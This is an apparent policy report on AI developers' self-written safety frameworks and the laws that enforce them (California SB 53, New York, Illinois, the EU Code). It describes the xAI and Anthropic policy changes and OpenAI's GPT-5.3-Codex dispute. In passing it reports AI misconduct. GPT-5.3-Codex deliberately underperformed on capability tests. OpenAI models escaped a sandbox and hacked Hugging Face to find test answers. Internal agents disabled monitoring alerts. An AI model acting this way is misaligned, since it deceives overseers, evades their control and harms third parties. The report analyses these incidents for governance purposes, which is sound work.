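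OpenAI's reading has some logic. The safeguards are meant to address the risks in the neighbouring column, and the risk of a model escaping control is described there as depending on autonomy. The last column is also headed "guidelines", which is a weak word for requirements.

The wording favours the Midas Project, though. OpenAI put the condition about autonomy in its explanation of the risk and left it out of both the trigger and the safeguard. The framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims that OpenAI might make to show that it is protected against a misaligned model. So OpenAI was supposed to use its assessment of safeguards to argue, with evidence, that a model isn't autonomous enough to be dangerous. It instead used that argument to explain why it needed no such assessment.

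In its table of risks still under research, OpenAI responds to long-range autonomy by requiring a misalignment safeguards report for any model that is High or Critical in any tracked category. Read literally, this requires a report even without a finding of autonomy, which would make sense for an ability that the company could not yet measure well. But the column is headed "Potential response", and the literal reading would also cover every model that OpenAI has treated as High in biology since ChatGPT Agent in July 2025.

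#### Proxy tests for autonomy

OpenAI's reading also depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy, which the company could not measure directly. It admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests or threshold for long-range autonomy and had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy on those proxies and that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not be sure, since an earlier, weaker model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

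Other evidence in the system card is mixed. OpenAI wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model make progress on hard cyber tasks over tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, which the security company Irregular uses to test whether a model can plan and carry out multistage attacks.

When the evidence is this uncertain, the result depends on whether the model is presumed dangerous or safe. OpenAI treated the model as dangerous in cybersecurity because it could not rule the danger out, but as safe in autonomy because it had not seen the danger demonstrated. If it had applied its cybersecurity rule to autonomy, it would probably have needed the safeguards even on its own reading of the table.

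#### The admission and what followed

OpenAI conceded in a note in the system card that the existing wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify its intended meaning in later versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, did not think the documents looked ambiguous. He wrote that the company seemed to be blaming unclear criteria to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

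Measured against the conditions for enforceability, the clause was weakest at the point where the dispute arose.

| Condition | The misalignment clause in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Named party | Clear enough, since OpenAI was writing about its own models |
| Mandatory wording | "Require", but under the heading "guidelines" |
| Clear trigger | Disputed, and with no figure for "large-scale" |
| Test and pass mark | Only proxies for autonomy |
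| Fixed version | A dated text, whose meaning OpenAI explained on the day of release |
| Evidence | A public summary of a confidential report |
| Enforcer | California's Attorney General |
| Sanction | Up to $1 million per violation |

The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Its public actions since then have concerned a different event. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues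 OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026).

The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. Its caption cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53, but an unfair competition claim can rest on the breach of another statute. Bonta appears to have announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex, so no court or regulator has settled which reading of the table was right. The Hugging Face attack doesn't settle it either, because it involved other models five months later, but it does show that OpenAI had good reason to worry about models escaping their test environments.

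### Precise rules or flexible ones

A more precise clause would have prevented most of this argument, but a company that knows the pass mark can train a model to barely meet it. Gallagher reports that xAI set a limit of 50% on a test of lying and later released a model that scored 49%. That may have been luck or an honest effort to meet the limit, and the score alone isn't enough to tell.

The model being tested can also distort the result. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about its abilities in subjects such as biology. In some cases it reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities therefore doesn't always mean the model lacks them.

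Tests also go out of date. OpenAI has stopped reporting school-level and college-level hacking puzzles because they became too easy for its models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use, which existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests. A company that did only what a fixed checklist required would have had no reason to pause. The policy analyst Dean Ball makes a related case for leaving detailed rules out of legislation. According to Gallagher, Ball argues that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should lead.

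A rule that could force a company to stop work while its competitors continue also gives its staff a strong reason to find that the rule doesn't apply. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, has said that its strict thresholds created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not think that this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

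Vague rules leave that pressure in place and make it harder for outsiders to see whether a company has given in to it. If the pass mark is fixed, a company that wants to avoid finding that its model has crossed a threshold has to alter the test or misreport the score, and either could leave evidence. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders make the decision. An outsider who disagrees can't point to a specific step as the breach.

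Even a rule that sounds strict can leave this discretion in place. For models at the Critical level in cybersecurity, the April 2025 text requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that level for its upcoming model Astra. It paused the internal activities that did not yet meet stricter security controls and made plans to continue the rest of the development safely. Whether this followed the April 2025 rule depends on whether those controls amounted to a Critical standard, and OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether they did. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it also controls how long any halt lasts.

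The risk that tests will become outdated is a better reason to revise rules often than to write them vaguely. A company can combine a precise minimum with a general duty to act on any serious danger it discovers, so that it can't use passing the named tests as an excuse to ignore a new problem. It can also state in advance that an uncertain result counts as crossing the threshold.

A company that writes its own rules may make them precise but easy to meet, which is why Gallagher wants outsiders to write the standards. In US financial reporting, a private board of experts sets the accounting rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which government sets the outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways of achieving them. No such institution exists for AI yet, so developers can still choose their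 own rules and decide how to interpret them.

OpenAI could have avoided the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex without a new institution. If it wanted the safeguards to depend on autonomy, it could have added that condition to the table and published the change before releasing the model, which The Midas Project argued was the least it should have done. OpenAI would have kept its flexibility, and critics could have objected to the weaker rule before the model was in use.

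## How well organisations keep to standards they issue themselves

The largest study of whether AI companies keep their safety promises examined commitments they made to the White House. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed in July 2023, eight more signed that September, and Apple joined a year later. Their promises included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting them against theft and reporting on their limitations. The commitments were voluntary, with no penalties and no system for checking compliance, though they were not purely self-issued because the companies made them to a government.

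In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered each one for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

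Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average was 17% or 23%, depending on Palantir's score, which the paper lists as zero in one place and full marks in another. Even if Palantir gets full marks, ten of the 16 companies scored zero. Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws (34%) and on testing their models for dangerous abilities (35%).

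A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its commitment. Only one of the eight commitments was to publish anything, and describing security in detail may help thieves. Since developers have commercial reasons to guard their weights, some of the zeros probably reflect secrecy more than neglect. Others went to companies that mostly don't build models.

Some high scores are just as doubtful. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated audio and images, partly because those that generate neither got the points automatically. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which they would want to advertise anyway. The study cannot separate what companies did because of their promises from what they would have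 done regardless.

### Scoring the documents

Researchers at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored the commitments in twelve developers' safety frameworks on 65 criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

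The researchers adapted their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods, so low scores are unsurprising. But a company that adopted the best existing provision for each criterion from among the twelve companies would score 54%. Most companies could therefore improve a great deal by using provisions that others have already written.

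METR found some form of accountability in all twelve frameworks, but when Stelling and colleagues scored how much the companies had committed to, the median for governance was only 20%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and eight on having an executive in charge of risk.

A score like this can overrate or underrate a company's conduct, because a careful company may write down less than a careless one. For example, xAI had promised to share its test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A company also earns points for having a threshold, even one too high to catch anything. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge these problems and disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

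Eight companies appear in both studies.

| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Framework (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The order is similar in both columns. Publishing raises a company's score in both studies, so a company that simply publishes more will do well in each. The similar order therefore doesn't show that companies with fuller frameworks behave better.

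The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is uncertain how effective these frameworks are. It notes that outsiders have done little to assess whether developers comply, because most frameworks are new, public information is scarce and no standardised external audits exist. The main evidence on compliance therefore comes from individual cases.

### A broken rule at xAI

Most frameworks are too vague for an outsider to prove a breach, but xAI's included a numerical limit. Its Risk Management Framework of 20 August 2025 (xAI, 2025) allowed a model to be deployed only if its dishonesty rate was below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer when someone pressures it to lie. Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model, which xAI released anyway.

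xAI wrote in the model card that the result did not "currently pose serious concerns", because it had designed the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. It did not mention the 50% limit. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, pointed out that the limit had no exception for coding models. The Information then reported the release as a breach of xAI's policy.

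xAI did have a possible defence. At the end of its framework it called it "conceivable" that the benefits of some types of release would outweigh the risks identified by a benchmark. But it didn't cite this provision in the model card, and it didn't weigh benefits against the risk of dishonesty there. The better reading is that xAI broke its rule. The evidence is much clearer than in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, where the two sides disagreed about what the rule required.

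The breach may not have made anyone less safe, because the rule was a poor test of whether a model is dangerous. In one MASK question, a model plays a zoo's marketing assistant and must say whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The AI Lab Watch post argues that willingness to lie on instruction has little to do with whether a model secretly pursues goals of its own, and that even if the two were closely related, a 50% limit would be far too high.

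xAI (2025) kept the limit when it revised the framework that December. By June 2026 the limit had gone. xAI (2026) now bases its final decision on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", and the text contains no numerical limit that a model could fail. xAI published no explanation of the change, so its motive is unknown. Still, a company that publishes a number makes it possible for outsiders to catch it breaking the rule, which gives it a reason to stop publishing numbers.

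Companies sometimes follow their own standards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI classified as High in cybersecurity in April 2026. OpenAI added safeguards, set up a programme for trusted users and published its test results. In the same month, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a simulated cyberattack in six of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so any precautions Anthropic took in response went beyond what the policy required. A study of compliance would therefore have found no breach.

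### A changed rule at Anthropic

In every version of its policy up to 2.2, Anthropic committed to pause if its models outgrew its safeguards, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic must also now publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models, with outside review in some circumstances. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic will grade its own progress towards them.

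This differed from what xAI did. A company breaks a standard when it does something that the version in force forbids. Anthropic instead replaced the text of its policy, which had always allowed the board to amend it. Anthropic also wrote that it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher safety levels. Keeping the old text and ignoring it at those levels would have been a breach.

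Anthropic gave several reasons for the change:

- If one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.
- The tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
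- Governments had been slow to act on AI safety.
- One company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but it said that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

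According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe that it broke its commitments, and some have concluded that such commitments from AI companies are worthless. They ask why anyone else should make this promise if Anthropic can't.

The argument about competitors is reasonable, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. A promise to stop is useful mainly when stopping would be expensive, and Anthropic withdrew this one as that point came closer. But the old promise was weaker than it sounded. Stelling and colleagues note that under version 2.2 Anthropic could already lower its required safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones. That exception covered part of the problem Anthropic described, and the company would have had to justify using it in a particular case, whereas version 3.0 has no pause commitment and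 so requires no such justification.

Anthropic's old policy seems to have changed what the company did. Anthropic says that, to meet its own level 3 standard, it developed better software for blocking dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, and that it had those safeguards running in May 2025. This is the company's own account, but it suggests that a self-issued rule can work when the company has the means to follow it.

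### How often companies weaken their standards

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) is the closest thing to a 2026 update of the framework scores, though it measures changes in the text and doesn't rescore the frameworks. Zhu compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks, covering 12 revisions and 710 commitments. About 75% of the significant changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. That share falls to slightly less than half if the 173 new commitments are also counted as changes.

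Zhu also checked whether the company's own account of the revision disclosed each change. For 64% of changes, the account did not identify both the change and its direction. This share was higher for weakenings (70%) than for strengthenings (52%). For 30% of all changes, the account did not include even a general description.

Anthropic's version 3.0 made 86 significant changes. Despite the company's long public explanation, 58 failed the strict test and 27 failed even the lenient one. One of the 27 removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic usually publishes a marked-up copy showing every edit, but it didn't publish one for this revision, its largest.

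The exact percentages deserve some caution because Zhu was the only human to classify the changes, and language models made by Anthropic did the first pass and the reliability checks. Two of those models often differed from Zhu in classifying whether a company had fully announced a change, but they also classified most changes as weakening the text. A weaker text doesn't prove weaker practice, but it reduces what anyone can later accuse the company of breaking.

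### The chemical industry's experience

Other industries have a longer record with self-issued standards. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies responded with Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes. It began in Canada, and the main US trade association adopted it in the late 1980s. The association required its members to take part, but at first the US programme had no outside verification and no explicit penalties for members that fell short.

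In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using the reports of toxic releases that US law requires from factories. They found that dirtier companies were more likely to join, and that members then improved more slowly than non-members. This alone doesn't show that membership slowed their improvement, since the companies that joined were different from the start.

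Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for that difference in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. In a companion study, however, they found that membership reduced accidents by nearly 70%. A likely explanation is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

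These studies cover the period before the US association began to require outside certification in the mid-2000s. Some evidence that certification helps comes from ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard under which outside auditors can certify companies. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, in *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), studied about 3,000 US facilities and found that certified ones reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. But ISO 14001 differs from Responsible Care in more than its audits, and experiments have found that auditors' honesty depends on who chooses and pays them.

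The comparison with AI is imperfect. A chemical company could benefit from Responsible Care's reputation while other members did the work. An AI developer publishes its framework under its own name, so critics could blame xAI for Grok Code Fast 1 without blaming the whole industry. The early joiners also look different. In the White House study, the first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, whereas Responsible Care attracted the dirtier firms. But an AI framework can require a company to hold back its most valuable product, giving the company a stronger reason to cheat than most chemical companies had.

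The accident results suggest that developers will keep to their standards most reliably on risks that would hurt them directly, such as the theft of their models, and less reliably on harm that falls mainly on other people. Nobody can yet test this properly, because AI has no equivalent of the legally required measure of harm that King and Lenox used, which covered both members and non-members. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so there is also no good comparison group of developers without a framework.

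## Laws that bind a developer to its own framework

When xAI released a model in August 2025 that had failed the company's own honesty test, no AI safety law required it to keep its promise. Since 1 January 2026, a California law has required the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, but it leaves most of the content to them. New York and Illinois have since passed close copies.

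These laws let each company decide in its own framework how dangerous a model may be and which tests it must run, and the state can then fine the company for breaking that framework. If Example AI promises to block 95 of 100 harmful actions, it can be fined for blocking fewer, while the same statute can enforce almost nothing against a rival that promises only to "monitor appropriately".

### SB 53 clause by clause

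State senator Scott Wiener first proposed a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom signed its narrower successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) lists the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and several other industry groups among the opponents of SB 53.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. It requires a framework only from "large" frontier developers, those that had more than $500 million in revenue, together with their affiliates, in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents. A bank that only uses someone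 else's model has no duties under the law, whatever its size.

The framework must address catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A single patient's death caused by a hospital's dosing assistant would fall far outside this definition.

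A large developer must describe how it approaches ten subjects:

1. using national standards, international standards and industry best practices
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing models against them
3. applying safeguards based on those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
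6. updating the framework
7. protecting unreleased model weights
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. governing all this internally
10. managing risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight

A company that leaves a required subject out of its framework breaks SB 53, which penalises failure to publish "a compliant document". But the company only has to describe its approach to each subject, so it can set a capability threshold wherever it likes. It could probably satisfy the fifth item, on the use of outside assessors, by truthfully stating that it rarely hires them.

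The company must "implement" and "comply with" the framework it has written. These words turn a voluntary policy into a legal duty, and the penalty clause lists failure to comply with the framework as a separate violation.

The company must review its framework at least once a year and publish the new text with a justification within 30 days of any material change. It doesn't need anyone's approval, even to weaken the framework. Anthropic was therefore free to remove its pause commitment in February 2026, and its long public explanation is the kind of justification the clause requires. xAI may be more exposed, since it published no explanation when it dropped its 50% limit on dishonesty. The Attorney General would first have to show that xAI was a large frontier developer and that the change was material.

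SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish, with each new model, a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. It may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe the kind of information removed and keep the full version for five years.

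Another clause forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest belief without a reasonable basis is no defence. The exemption covers only statements. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a reasonable misreading of the framework might have excused OpenAI for claiming that it had complied, but it would not have excused any missing safeguards.

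The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. People harmed by a model can't claim compensation under the penalty clause, though the Act leaves their rights under other laws intact. The Act does not explain how to count violations, so if a company runs a model for 30 days without a promised safeguard, the state might call that one violation or 30.

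The Attorney General will often learn of a breach only if an insider reports it. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report violations to him, and lets them sue if the company retaliates. Other staff have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending law, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), replaced most of the text with California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE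 Act to Align More Closely with California*, it also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they had been. The December text had set them at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, which the other two states do not. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three laws.

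| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Same | Same |
| Framework duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
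| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law and can make rules under it. These provisions, which the table omits, may prove to be New York's most important difference. If the office defines "in detail" strictly, it could end the vaguest frameworks without a new statute. Developers must also get the office's agreement to report on internal use on any schedule other than quarterly, whereas California lets them choose their own.

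### The European Union's Code of Practice

The European Union also lets developers write their own frameworks, but the European Commission judges whether the frameworks are good enough. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, protect their models against theft and report serious incidents. It presumes systemic risk when a model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and has no revenue test.

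The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary. A provider that signs the safety chapter promises to write a safety framework and give it to the Commission. The framework must cover four risks: loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Meta refused to sign when the Code appeared. A provider that does not sign must show that it complies with the Act in another adequate way.

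If a company sets its threshold for biological weapons so high that no model could reach it, California could not fine the company for breaking that threshold. In the EU, the company could follow its framework perfectly and still break the law, because the AI Act itself imposes the duty to reduce systemic risk. The drawback for the company is that it can't be sure in advance that the Commission will find its framework adequate.

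The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and require a provider to add safeguards. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By early December 2026 the Commission appears to have announced no fine or withdrawal under these powers, so nobody yet knows how strictly it will judge a framework.

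### What a breach could cost

For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum EU fine is 3%, or $1.5 billion. That is 1,500 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

| Maximum penalty | Amount | Share of annual revenue | Time the company takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 0.002% | About 10 minutes |
| New York or Illinois, one repeat violation | $3 million | 0.006% | About half an hour |
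| European Union | $1.5 billion | 3% | About 11 days |

California could narrow the gap by counting many violations, but even if a court accepted a separate violation for every day of a year, the total would be $365 million, about a quarter of the EU maximum. Actual fines in either place could be much lower than these maximums, and a company might care more about the publicity than the money. But SB 53 gives the Attorney General no power like the Commission's to take a model off the market, and for a company of this size, removal would be a more serious threat than a fine.

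### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack in an isolated environment, with the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks switched off. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test. At least two models took part: GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

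Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. In its November lawsuit, the California Department of Justice alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, and that in earlier weeks OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that agents were getting out.

#### Why OpenAI did not have to report it

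SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- access to model weights, or their theft or modification, without authorisation, if it results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

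OpenAI had lost control of its models, but the attack doesn't fit any of the first three kinds because it isn't known to have injured anyone or caused anything close to $1 billion in damage.

The deception clause is harder to dismiss. Its exception for evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior" applies only to that clause, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not to see whether models would deceive OpenAI. The exception is therefore narrower than KQED suggested when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. A better reason for not requiring a report is that exploiting a software flaw isn't obviously deception. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state concluded the attack did not meet the reporting threshold.

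A later discovery may be closer to what the clause describes. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The public can't easily check whether the company also filed an incident report with the state, because SB 53 exempts those reports from California's public records law.

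New York and Illinois copied California's definition of an incident. Their shorter, 72-hour deadlines would have made no difference in July, because nothing had to be reported under that definition. The EU Code covers more, since its signatories promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, even if nobody is hurt. That seems to fit the attack better, although OpenAI could dispute how the Code applies to a model it had not yet released.

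#### Whether the models were "Critical"

OpenAI could have broken SB 53 without having to report to the state if its models had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and it had not applied the safeguards its Preparedness Framework requires during development at that level. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal.

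The attack is some evidence that at least one of the models was Critical. The models found a previously unknown flaw, and nobody directed them to Hugging Face. Their only goal was to pass a test. But one successful attack does not show that they could break into many critical systems. They also relied partly on stolen credentials, and Hugging Face caught them. The second route to Critical fits the facts better than the first, but it depends on whether Hugging Face counts as a well-defended target and whether the attack was new enough.

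OpenAI makes that judgment itself, so the state would have to show that the company misapplied its own framework, not just that someone else would have decided differently. The state would also have to show that the threshold belongs to the framework OpenAI published for SB 53, because the company issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May partly for SB 53. No court has ruled on either point. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it was still preparing.

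#### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026, a month after disclosing its part in the attack, it asked California to strengthen the law. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that it wanted the law to require monitoring of new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

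Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" protecting established companies from smaller rivals. OpenAI had made a similar argument to Newsom a year earlier: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." But most start-ups would be exempt if California applied the new duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as it does with the framework duty. OpenAI would benefit if its large competitors had to pay for compliance, because it says its own new safeguards have already brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

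OpenAI's motives matter less than whether the proposal would fix the problem. Monitoring during evaluation might have caught the July escape earlier. But officials still wouldn't hear about such an escape unless California also changed the definition of an incident. Wiener told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong but that more work remained. By September, according to Pho, he was calling the choice of the narrower law a mistake.

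### Do these laws reward vague frameworks?

SB 53 makes a precise promise riskier for a company than a vague one, and it sets no minimum standard to prevent vague promises. If xAI had broken its numerical limit on dishonesty after the law took effect, the Attorney General would have had a simple case. Under xAI's current framework, which relies on "an overall judgment", he would have to argue that the company had judged badly.

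The timing of recent changes fits this objection. Anthropic removed its pause commitment less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, and xAI dropped its limit within the law's first six months. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, found in a safety index cited by KQED that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. This does not show that the law caused the changes. Anthropic gave other reasons, and a possible fine of $1 million gives a company little incentive either to rewrite a policy or to follow it. Lawyers may worry more about how a broken promise would look in other lawsuits.

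The main defence of these laws is that they produce evidence for better rules later. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and others, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that regulate too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait may expose people to serious risks. SB 53 leaves the choice of methods to the companies, which have most of the expertise, and makes them disclose information that officials can check. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) similarly calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

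Some contributors to the Carnegie report have since joined organisations with a stake in the law. Of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic and Michael Chen is at the California office that receives incident reports. Dean Ball, an adviser, is at OpenAI. They did the work before they moved, and readers can test the argument without relying on their independence.

In its first year, the law has had mixed results as a source of evidence. The Midas Project built its case about GPT-5.3-Codex from OpenAI's published documents, as disclosure is meant to allow, although OpenAI was already publishing such documents before SB 53. But the public learned about the Hugging Face attack because both companies chose to announce it, and a developer that kept quiet about a similar escape might not have broken any reporting rule. Ziosi accepts that California still has to ensure that enough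 information about serious incidents reaches the government.

From January 2027, SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend changes each year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so the legislature would have to address this gap on its own initiative.

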